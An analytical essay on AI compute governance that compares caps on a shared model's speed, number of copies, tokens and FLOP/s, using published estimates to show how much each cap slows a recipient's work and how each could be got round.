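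Epoch AI assumes that a person thinks 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about 8 per second. By that measure, today's leading models think at six to nine times human speed, and a copy held to 5 tokens per second thinks more slowly than a person. But a model may need far more tokens than a person to reach the same conclusion. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites Amodei's estimate that AI systems run at 10 to 100 times human speed, and notes that systems relying on very long reasoning for their intelligence may end up slower than people, even without a speed cap.

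The number of tokens per task matters as much as the speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations in which the model succeeded more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes for a typical computer-use task, compared with about 75 for Sol. If part of that saving comes from writing fewer tokens, a recipient given the newer model under an unchanged speed cap will finish its work sooner.

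### When seconds or hours decide

A deadline can turn delay into prevention. If a job must finish within D seconds and V of those are waiting, the longest chain of reasoning that fits is:

L = s × (D − V)

Suppose a hospital's security team has ten minutes to stop an intruder from reaching its backups, and collecting logs and testing a fix will take two of those minutes. In the remaining eight, a copy running at 50 tokens per second can write 24,000 tokens, while one running at 5 per second can write only 2,400. More copies would let the team examine more machines at once, but each slower copy would still be limited to 2,400 tokens.

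In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how much worse models can perform when they answer without reasoning first. They gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to look up one word after another and keep a running total. Answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete four steps. DeepSeek-R1, the version that reasons before it answers, completed more than 100 in one go, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. The results show that a recipient without enough time for reasoning may get much worse answers from a model whose weights are unchanged, but they don't show the effect of a tenfold cut, because the experiment compared reasoning with no reasoning.

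Slower copies hurt a defender more than an attacker. An attacker can spend months preparing with a slow model, have it write ordinary software, and then launch that software at full speed. A defender can also prepare, by fixing weaknesses and writing emergency plans, but during the attack it still needs fast reasoning to respond to whatever it failed to foresee. This argument is based on how attack and defence work in general, and a provider would want to test it in exercises before throttling an ally's cyber defences.

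The fastest trading firms act within fractions of a second, so a model that needs more than a second to write 100 tokens is already too slow to compete with them. Speed caps matter when traders compete on slower tasks, such as working out what a company's announcement means for its share price. An analysis of 500 tokens takes 7 seconds at 71 tokens per second and 100 seconds at 5. If the price moves within a minute, the slower analysis may be worthless even if it is correct.

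Some military decisions must be made in seconds, such as how to intercept a missile, while others can take weeks, such as how to move an army. If a planning staff has six hours, one copy could generate a chain of about a million tokens at 50 tokens per second, or 108,000 at 5. Even the smaller figure allows a lot of reasoning, and officers would spend much of the six hours waiting for reports anyway. The cap hurts more if the enemy has an uncapped model and can revise its plans several times before the recipient revises its own once.

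### Does speed matter more than throughput?

Some people who expect AI to transform research argue that serial speed matters more than the total number of tokens. Extra copies bring diminishing returns because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. A faster model finishes theoretical and software work proportionally sooner, and it may also find ways to make itself faster, compounding the gains. On this view, a model that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could fit decades of theoretical progress into a year, and a speed cap would remove its most valuable feature.

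The counterargument is that research can go only as fast as its experiments. A faster model doesn't make cells grow or materials age any faster, and AI research is also subject to delays, since testing an idea can take weeks of training on a limited supply of chips.

Amdahl's law implies that a speed cap delays research more when thinking makes up a larger share of the work and experiments a smaller one. A research programme might take people ten years, nine of thinking and one of experiments. A model thinking at 100 times human speed would finish it in about 13 months, nearly all of them spent on experiments. Capping the model at ten times human speed would stretch this to about 23 months. If experiments took five of the ten years, the same cap would lengthen the programme by only 9%, from 5.05 years to 5.5. With no experiments, the cap would lengthen it from about five weeks to a year.

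The projects in these examples are invented, and a recipient could change how much of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments. It might run several experiments at once, or use more of the model's reasoning to decide which ones to skip. Either would shorten the waiting and make the model's speed matter more. The same cap can also affect two recipients very differently. A tenfold slowdown would make a mathematics institute's work take nearly ten times as long, but it might barely delay a vaccine programme that waits months for trial results.

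## What does a recipient lose when it may run fewer copies?

A recipient under a copy cap loses only what the extra copies would have added, which depends on whether they would have made more attempts at the same problem, divided up one project, or worked through unrelated tasks. A mathematics institute with one long proof to write might lose very little, because a single copy can write the proof and still runs at full speed.

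### Many attempts at one problem

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that usually fails at a problem may still solve it now and then. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, ten attempts succeed 9.6% of the time, 100 attempts 63% of the time, and 1,000 attempts almost always.

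| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Cutting 1,000 attempts to 100 barely lowers the chance of success on the easiest of these problems, but it removes most of that chance on the hardest. A cap on copies therefore reduces success most on problems the model can barely solve.

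A recipient that may run fewer copies can still make the same number of attempts by running them for longer, so without a deadline it loses only time. Suppose each attempt takes 60,000 tokens, or 20 minutes at 50 tokens per second. A thousand copies make 1,000 attempts in 20 minutes, while 100 copies need ten rounds, which take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured how much repeated attempts improve a model's results. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug. With 250 attempts per bug it fixed 56%, more than the 43% that the best system at the time fixed in a single attempt. The extra attempts helped less than they would have if all the bugs were equally hard, because the model had almost no chance of fixing some of them. If every bug had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt,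 ten attempts would have fixed 82% of them.

On several sets of tasks, the share of problems solved rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, models such curves statistically, with a measure of the remaining failures shrinking as a power of the number of attempts. If the SWE-bench gains were also equal for each tenfold increase, cutting attempts from 250 to 25 would have lowered the share solved by about 17 percentage points.

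All this assumes that someone can tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Software often comes with tests, and a computer can check a formal proof. In areas without an automatic check, *Large Language Monkeys* tried majority voting and scoring the answers with a second model. Both methods stopped improving much after several hundred attempts, so a recipient that relies on them would lose little under a cap of, say, 500 copies.

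Voting among more answers can reduce accuracy. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) gave a small open model a puzzle about choosing among four candidates. Each of five agents saw shared evidence that favoured the wrong candidate and only part of the evidence for the right one. A vote among five answers was correct 7.7% of the time, and a vote among 30 only 1.0%, because most answers shared the same mistake. One copy that saw all the evidence was correct 92.5% of the time.

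### Several agents on one project

An agent is a model that acts in several steps, such as searching the web or running code. Several agents can divide a project among themselves, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when this helps. It compared single agents with four kinds of small team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, so each member could take fewer steps.

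| Type of task | Team's success rate relative to one agent, from worst to best kind of team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Workplace tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the reports on its operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. The crafting game did not divide naturally into separate jobs. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object. One team assigned an agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent. The team used up its budget on messages between the agents.

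Teams also compounded their mistakes: by one measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked without checking one another and 4.4-fold when a coordinator reviewed their work. Once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding more agents tended to lower the score. The small losses in fixing bugs are uncertain because each configuration was tested on only 20 bugs.

These results have an important limit when applied to throttling. Kim and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation among more agents, whereas a recipient that loses nine-tenths of its copies also loses the computation those copies would have done. They also compared success rates, not finishing times, and a team that scores no better than one agent with the same amount of computation may still finish sooner.

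Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine earlier studies suggests that much of the apparent benefit of teamwork comes from this extra computation. A team beat a single attempt by one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the model could make several independent attempts and combine them. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt averaged 67.0% accuracy, five agents debating one another averaged 71.5%, and a vote among five independent answers averaged 74.7%. But six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so these counts don't show how often teams help in general.

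*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) similarly found that one agent matched or beat teams of agents on questions that require linking several facts, when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. The paper's theory predicts that teams will catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long text.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It compared teams with voting on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, using similar amounts of computing. Debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than voting, and a method in which models build on one another's drafts scored 2.7 points higher. On the same exam, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debate made no clear difference and that building on drafts scored 7.2 points lower. The results may differ because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used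 copies of one small model, which tend to make the same mistakes, while the other study varied which models took part.

Large teams seem to help most when a project divides cleanly and a computer can check each piece. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes software along with a proof that it works, splitting the proof into smaller goals. Up to about 1,200 calls to the model, one coordinated system did better than two separate ones sharing the same number of calls. For agents working in sequence, this held up to about 22 calls.

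*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in ordinary app development, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that. Token use doesn't measure the speed or quality of the work, so eight is only a rough guide to how many agents a project needs. At eight agents per project, a recipient with 1,000 copies could run 125 projects, and one cut to 100 copies could run 12. The recipient would lose most of its projects, but the rest could continue as before.

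### Bulk work on separate tasks

When a recipient's work consists of independent cases, such as millions of tax returns to check or an archive to translate, its output falls in exact proportion to the number of copies. The copies don't wait for one another or repeat one another's work. If a case takes 10,000 tokens, a copy writing 50 tokens per second finishes one every 200 seconds. Cutting the number of copies from 1,000 to 100 would then reduce output from 432,000 cases a day to 43,200.

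The value of the work should fall by less than that, because a recipient can drop the least important cases first. A tax office might check only the returns that simpler software has marked as suspicious. This works only if the recipient can tell in advance which cases matter.

Live services are harder to ration because demand varies through the day. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) places the burden of proof on designs that use several agents to serve a user, which suggests starting with one copy per person. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on a personal website, assumes that commercial services use only half their capacity to leave room for peaks. On that assumption, a recipient allowed 1,000 copies could keep an average of only 500 busy with live requests, though it could give the idle ones work that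 can wait.

### Research and the exponent λ

Research falls between the single long proof and the pile of tax returns. Extra researchers help, but with diminishing returns, which economists often represent with a power law:

pace of progress ∝ N^λ

Here N is the number of researchers working in parallel, and λ (lambda) measures how well their efforts add up. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, as in bulk work, while at λ = 0 extra researchers add nothing. If AI copies do the research, a copy cap slows it more when λ is higher.

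| λ | Slowdown with 10 times fewer copies | Slowdown with 100 times fewer copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times | 16 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 32 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 40 times |

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses λ = 0.6 for AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technology as a whole, with data from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on research between 1930 and 2015. Both values are assumed inputs to the calculations.

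Historical data can't easily supply a better figure, because ideas became harder to find as the number of researchers grew, and the records show only the combined effect. So Forethought says its best evidence is about a ratio called the returns to research, which is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. Even this ratio is uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges for three areas of AI that extend above and below 1, the value at which fully automated research would start to speed itself up, and warns that the underlying data are poor.

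In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects to using any fixed λ, because it would imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to try out one improvement before designing the next. Trammell therefore proposes a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. The ceiling rises as tools for dividing and combining their work improve.

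Large numbers of AI copies might be able to work together productively, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies think alike, and Trammell suggests that the physicists Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

If Trammell is right, a research programme loses nothing from a copy cap set above the ceiling, though the same cap may start to limit its progress later as coordination tools improve. The ceiling is unknown. Trammell proposes finding it by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring when the extra agents stop helping. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) set up a small comparison of this kind, in which four research agents work independently, share what they have learned, or both share and take on specialised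 roles. Four agents are far too few to locate a ceiling that might be in the thousands.

### Do chips for experiments run out first?

AI research also needs computing power to test ideas, and a recipient with many copies but few chips would have them waiting in line. Forethought's model of automated AI research includes both. Leaving out the difficulty of finding new ideas, it gives:

pace of progress ∝ (N^λ)^α × C^(1 − α)

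C is the computing power available for experiments, and α is the share of progress that comes from thinking. Forethought sets α at 0.5, so the exponent on the number of copies is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Cutting the number of copies tenfold would then only halve the pace of research. Forethought's range for the combined exponent is 0.15 to 0.6, so the same cut would slow research by a factor of between 1.4 and 4.

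In Forethought's model, running 30 times as many copies speeds up research 2.8 times, while making each copy think 30 times faster speeds it up 5.5 times, because faster thinking doesn't create duplicate work. By the same formula, cutting speed tenfold would slow research 3.2 times and cutting the number of copies tenfold would slow it 2 times, although both cuts remove the same number of tokens. This difference follows from the model's design, and nobody has tested it by throttling a research team.

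The formula also assumes that thinking can make up for missing experiments to a fair degree. If the two are closer to being strict complements, like drivers and lorries, extra copies are useless once every chip is busy. The recipient would then lose nothing from a copy cap unless it left too few copies to keep the chips busy. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the main attempt to measure how well one substitutes for the other, by Whitfill and Wu, was inconclusive.

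Other evidence is indirect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10%. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that many of the measured gains in AI software may come from better data and from a few methods that work best at large scale. If so, clever researchers without more computing power would achieve less than past progress implies.

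Forethought cites interviews by the forecasting project AI 2027, in which AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them by 40%. That is a smaller slowdown than Forethought's own model implies, so these researchers apparently thought computing power mattered less. However, most of them had probably never faced such a cut.

AI companies' spending suggests that they find extra copies increasingly useful. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reported in October that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month, about the same rate. A company would be unlikely to buy copies this fast if the copies spent most of their time waiting for chips. The growth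 started from a low base, though, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research budgets goes to running models.

A copy cap could matter more if AI took over the whole research process. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better AI would do more research, which would produce still better AI, possibly fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Much of this feedback comes from more efficient software that lets the same chips run more copies. Under a fixed cap on a shared model, the recipient couldn't add copies however efficient the software became, unless it used its discoveries to build an uncapped model of its own.

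Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In their model, each additional point on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and they roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%. They add that the figure has been rising and that their data are weak.

### How many copies could a developer run?

A cap on copies is easier to judge when compared with the number of copies the provider could run itself. Published estimates of that number differ widely, partly because some count running copies and others count how many human workers it would take to match the copies' output.

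*How large of an army could you make*, an online essay, estimates how much work copies of a model could do on the chips used to train it, with the 2022 model Chinchilla as an example. If training takes X operations over Z days, and a copy needs Y operations to do a year's work, those chips can do X / (Y × Z) years of work per day. For 2050, this gives about a million copies, each running at 100 times human speed. The essay's 80% interval spans three to six orders of magnitude, depending on the year.

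Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers depends heavily on what counts as a worker. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, for running models. When it instead divided the output of these chips by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, it got only about 100,000 workers.

| Estimate | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
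| *How large of an army could you make*, for 2050 | About 1 million copies at 100 times human speed | Developer reuses its training chips; a second of human-level thought takes 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Epoch AI, October 2025, from tokens | 7 million workers at OpenAI (90% interval 400,000 to around 300 million) | 19 trillion tokens a day; a worker's day equals 240,000 to 8 million tokens |
| Epoch AI, October 2025, from brain comparison | About 100,000 workers at OpenAI | 10²⁵ FLOP a day; a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
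| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, March 2026 | 6.8 million workers worldwide | Each writes about 100 tokens per second for 40 hours a week; services run at half capacity |

The number of workers worldwide in the last estimate is slightly lower than the number Epoch AI estimated at one company five months earlier. Each worker in the last estimate uses about 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day, 12 times the lowest figure Epoch AI used, which explains much of the difference.

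The number of copies also falls as models reason for longer. Ord points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that if a model needs 100 times as much computation per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. That would reduce Amodei's "millions" to tens of thousands.

Epoch AI's count of 19 trillion tokens a day is enough to keep about 3.7 million copies running around the clock at 60 tokens per second, which is close to the speed of today's leading models. A recipient limited to 1,000 copies at the same speed would do about 1/3,700 as much bulk work. If both sides put all their copies into AI research and had equal computing power for experiments, the recipient would progress only about 12 times more slowly under Forethought's central exponent of 0.3, with a range from 3.4 to about 140 times. If Trammell's ceiling is below 3.7 million copies, the provider's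 copies above it would add nothing, and the gap would be smaller still.

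## Which quantity should the limit count?

A recipient that hits one limit will look for another way to get more work done that the provider doesn't count. If it is allowed only a few copies, it can try to make each one faster. If its copies are slow, it can run more of them, and if it has a daily quota of tokens, it can try to finish each task with fewer. How well these substitutes work depends on how chips serve a model and how much the model gains from thinking longer.

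### How a batch serves many copies

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts with the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip and handles short texts. For each new token, the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, as described earlier, and performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each stream. Both jobs run at the same time, so each token takes as long as the slower of them:

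time per token = max(M × q / B, 2 × M × b / F)

M is the number of weights, q is the number of bytes per weight, and b is the number of streams in the batch. B is the chip's memory read speed in bytes per second, and F is its arithmetic speed in FLOP/s.

Suppose a chip reads 3 trillion bytes per second and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100. A model with 30 billion two-byte weights takes up 60 billion bytes, so the chip needs 20 milliseconds to read it. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds per stream.

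| Streams in the batch | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies | Arithmetic capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 30% |
| 333 | 50 | about 16,700 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 17 | about 16,700 | 100% |

The chip can run up to 333 copies without slowing any of them down, because it has to read the weights however many copies it runs. Beyond that, each copy slows down and their combined speed stays the same.

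An operator that wants more than 50 tokens per second has to spread the weights over several chips, so that each chip reads only its share. The chips must then exchange results several times in every layer of the model. These exchanges take longer as the number of chips grows, and past a certain point adding another chip makes the model slower. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, could reach at most 234 tokens per second, on 26 H100s. The maximum for the larger GPT-3 is 148, on 42 chips.

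If the links between chips could carry unlimited data, this top speed would cost only about three times as much per token as the cheapest arrangement. Real links are limited, and the data they must carry grows with the batch, so a fast service needs small batches. The chips then read all the weights to serve only a few streams. Long texts slow large batches further, because the chips must also read a separate record for each stream.

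*Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports results from InferenceX, a public benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In one configuration, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the throughput of each chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Since the number of copies is throughput divided by speed, each chip served roughly 300 times fewer copies at the fast setting.

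Morph's *InferenceX, explained* gives more points along the curve. They are for the open model Kimi K3, running on Nvidia's B300 chips and replaying the work of coding agents. The copies column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, each chip | Copies per chip, relative to the first row | Estimated cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
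| 50 | 6,083 | 100% | $0.10 |
| 100 | 4,051 | 33% | $0.15 |
| 150 | 2,075 | 11% | $0.30 |
| 200 | 2,027 | 8% | $0.31 |

A speed cap on its own can therefore increase a recipient's total output. In the configuration that Shan and colleagues describe, a recipient that ran each copy at 260 tokens per second could get about 30 times as many tokens from the same chips by slowing each copy to 25. It could no longer finish long chains of reasoning quickly, but it would have many more copies available for other work.

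A copy cap instead encourages the recipient to run each copy faster. If it has spare chips, it can do this by spreading each copy over more of them. By the Kimi K3 figures, raising a copy's speed from 50 to 200 tokens per second quadruples its output but takes 12 times as many chips. That is expensive, but a rich government might pay for it.

Commercial prices follow the same curve. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic charged 6 to 12 times the normal price for its fast mode. It explains that such a service needs smaller batches but no new hardware. The fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 now costs twice the standard price, so either the extra speed has become cheaper to provide or Anthropic's margin on it has shrunk.

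### When one copy thinks for longer

The recipient can also choose to spend more tokens on a task to get a better answer, which is called inference scaling. Ord reports that using 10 times as much computation on a task can improve performance by the same amount as increasing pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text, by a factor of 3 to 10. An earlier version of Ord's essay gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, or about a fivefold increase. This rule implies that a recipient forced to use a tenth as many tokens per task would get answers like those of a model trained with about a fifth of the computation.

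This is only a rough guide. The studies behind it date from 2021 and 2023, and Ord notes that the gains vary by task and often stop after a few tenfold increases. They are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming, and in tasks that take people a long time. Ord also warns, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, that many people misread the charts of these gains. The charts show computation on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means that each equal improvement requires several times as much computation as the last. A tenfold cut in tokens takes away one such step, which may be a small part of the model's total ability.

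Recent models can use far more tokens before they stop improving. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026) distinguishes models that stop improving at the longest reasoning they practised in training from models that continue to improve beyond it. Tillman's clearest evidence is a 2025 experiment, *The Markovian Thinker*, in which researchers trained two versions of a small model on competition mathematics. The first could reason for up to 24,000 tokens during training, and its score levelled off at about 30% when they later allowed more. The second was trained to write 8,000 tokens, delete all but the last 4,000 and continue from there. Its score was still rising at 128,000 tokens, where it reached about 35%.

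Tillman suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI achieved something similar in late 2025 or early 2026 by training models to summarise their own work when their context window fills up. The evidence is indirect, because neither company publishes how long its models reason in training. Tillman cites Ord, who used data from the UK AI Security Institute to compare what models gain from extra tokens with what people gain from extra time. To match what a person gains by working ten times as long, Claude Opus 4.5 needed 370 times as many tokens and Opus 4.6 needed only 46 times as many, though the error bars are large.

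If Tillman is right, a quota on total tokens does little to limit the hardest single task a recipient can attempt, because the recipient can save its whole allowance for one problem. A provider could try to limit the tokens spent on each task, but the recipient decides where one task ends and the next begins.

Longer reasoning also makes it harder to say what one copy is. Suppose a recipient wants to use 100 times as many tokens on a problem. It can let one stream run 100 times as long, or start 100 streams and combine their answers. Both use the same number of tokens, but a copy cap counts the first as one copy and the second as 100.

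Copies can also call helpers. Tillman mentions about 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked together on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gives little of the credit to the number of agents. If a provider counted each project or customer session as one copy, a group of agents like that would count as a single copy.

The safest definition counts every stream that is writing tokens at a given moment, whoever started it. Even then, a recipient could run more jobs than it has slots. The million-token job described earlier takes 5.6 hours of writing and 20 hours of waiting. A recipient with 1,000 slots could keep about 4,600 such jobs going by giving each slot to another job whenever its current one was waiting. Counting waiting copies too would not prevent this, because the recipient could save the text of a waiting job, close the copy and open a new one later.

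### What each unit leaves uncounted

| The provider limits | The recipient can still change |
|---|---|
| Tokens per second from each copy | The number of copies and how long they run |
| Copies running at once | The speed of each copy and the length of its reasoning |
| Total tokens per day | When it uses them and how many it spends on each task |
| FLOP/s | The size and efficiency of the model, and the precision of the arithmetic |
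| Chips | The serving software, the batch size and, if the limit is a plain count, the type of chip |

A provider can easily count tokens when it shares a model over a network, but the amount of useful work per token varies widely. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), an analysis of 151 runs across seven benchmarks, found that models that reason before answering may write orders of magnitude more tokens than models that answer directly. The extra tokens were more worthwhile on problems that need several steps of inference than on recall questions. A recipient under a token cap can therefore save tokens by turning off reasoning for easier work.

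The provider also has to decide how to count the text a model reads. Tillman describes a run in which Opus 4.6 was rewriting an existing program from scratch and was still improving it when a budget of a billion tokens ran out. The model had written only about 2 million of those tokens, so counting everything gives a total about 500 times larger than counting only what the model wrote. If the limit covered only written tokens, a recipient could feed in enormous archives and ask for one-word answers while using little of the limit. But counting all tokens equally would overstate the computation, because much of what an agent reads is text it has read before. In the coding sessions that Shan and colleagues plan to replay as a test, the typical request contains 140,000 tokens of input, and stored results could cover up to 99.2% of it.

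Counting FLOP/s avoids these problems but raises others. A limit could apply to the number of operations a chip performs or to the number it can perform. In the example above, a single copy on its own chip uses 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. A limit on operations performed would hardly restrict a recipient that ran a few very fast copies this way, while a limit on capacity would count a whole chip for each copy. MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, lists further weaknesses in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*: better data and algorithms make models more capable for the same FLOP, nobody knows precisely how computation after pre-training affects performance, and the rules for counting FLOP are still unsettled.

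An inspector can count chips, but some chips can do far more than others. The wafer-sized processor in the Cerebras CS-3 counts as one chip but has about 900,000 cores. Software can also increase a chip's output. Nvidia reports that new software tripled the output of each chip running gpt-oss-120b, from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens per second, while each user still got 100 tokens per second. Much of the gain came from having a small model draft several tokens for the large model to check at once. Nvidia sells the chips, so it had an incentive to pick a favourable case. Even so, a limit on chips is the only one of these limits that works when the recipient holds the weights.

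For a model shared over a network, limiting both the speed of each copy and the total throughput of all copies would close most of the gaps. With limits of 50 tokens per second per copy and 50,000 in total, a recipient could run 1,000 copies at full speed or more copies at lower speeds, but could not exceed either limit by rearranging its work. The throughput limit has to apply second by second, or at least minute by minute, because a daily quota would allow short bursts by far more copies.

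### What 10²⁰ FLOP/s would allow

*Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre's plan for preventing superintelligence, contains the most specific published limit on running speed. It proposes adjustable limits of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any AI output and 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the rate of computation. Applying Aguirre's rough conversion, the rate limit corresponds to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s or 10,000 of the newer B200s.

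To turn the rate into tokens, assume a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, a token costs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the chips use all of their arithmetic capacity, the limit allows:

10²⁰ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁸ tokens per second

That is 500 million tokens per second, enough for ten million copies at 50 tokens per second each. Over a day it comes to 43 trillion tokens, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-5's output in autumn 2025. Chips rarely run at full capacity, and a larger model would need more computation per token, so the true number of copies might be several times lower. That would still be a very large allowance for one recipient. The recipient with 1,000 copies in the earlier examples would need only 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of the limit.

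These figures assume that the limit covers everything the recipient runs, but Aguirre's definitions do not make this clear. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the rate as the computation used to produce the next output in a series, divided by the time between outputs. That computation includes every earlier calculation that could have changed the output. Copies that exchange messages therefore count as one system, because each copy's output depends on the others' work, while copies that never communicate count separately. On this reading, each unconnected copy running at 50 tokens per second counts as 10¹³ FLOP/s, and a recipient could run any number of them without approaching the limit.

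Aguirre also approximates the rate of a steadily running network as the speed of the whole cluster of chips. Under this approximation, unconnected copies in the same cluster do count together, but a recipient could double the allowance by splitting them between two clusters. The definition has another loophole because the chain of earlier calculations ends wherever a person has significantly changed the input. A recipient could hire people to rewrite messages between groups of copies, though this would slow the groups down a lot.

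The limit on total computation is stricter for a swarm that works on one project without human changes. Running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the swarm would reach the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, even if training the model had not counted toward it.

None of this is a serious fault in a plan meant to stop any single system from becoming superintelligent. But a provider that wants to limit how much work a recipient country can do would need a different rule, one that limits the total computation of all that country's copies, connected or not, and probably sets the limit far below 10²⁰.

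### Why fixed limits loosen

A compute cap set today will allow more work next year, because engineers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computation. If the computation needed for a task falls by a factor of r each year, a fixed cap allows r^t times as much work after t years. If r is 3, the cap allows 27 times as much work after three years. To hold the work constant over that period, an agency would have to lower a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s to about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

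The rate of improvement is uncertain. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold a year, which would loosen a fixed cap about 16-fold in three years. Ord estimates that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls about fourfold a year, or 64-fold in three years, but that figure includes cheaper chips as well as better methods. Both estimates come mainly from training, and the cost of running a model may fall at a different rate.

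Different improvements loosen different caps:

| Improvement | Caps that allow more work as a result |
|---|---|
| More tokens from the same chip | Chips |
| Fewer operations per token at the same quality | Chips, FLOP/s |
| Fewer tokens per task | All of them |

The number of tokens a given chip can produce can rise very quickly. Patel and colleagues found that software doubled the throughput of B200 chips at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. They found no improvement for the older H200 in one common setup, probably because engineers had already brought it close to its theoretical best. New chips bring larger gains. Patel and colleagues measured 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar from Nvidia's Blackwell generation as from the previous one, depending on the speed each user received. A cap on the number of chips, regardless of type, would become much looser with each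 such generation.

More efficient chips and software would let a recipient capped at 1,000 copies use less hardware, but not run more copies. A copy cap restricts a recipient less when the provider shares a better model, because a thousand copies that can each complete a week's project alone are far more useful than a thousand that need help every hour. Without a speed cap, each copy may also become faster. Shan and colleagues report that software called TileRT reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s in a standard test, up from a previous best of 181, although it could serve only one request at a time.

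The two kinds of cap therefore need different rules for revision. For a cap on FLOP/s or chips, an agency could keep a fixed set of tasks and measure every few months how much computation the best available system needs to complete them:

new cap = old cap × (computation needed now / computation needed when the cap began)

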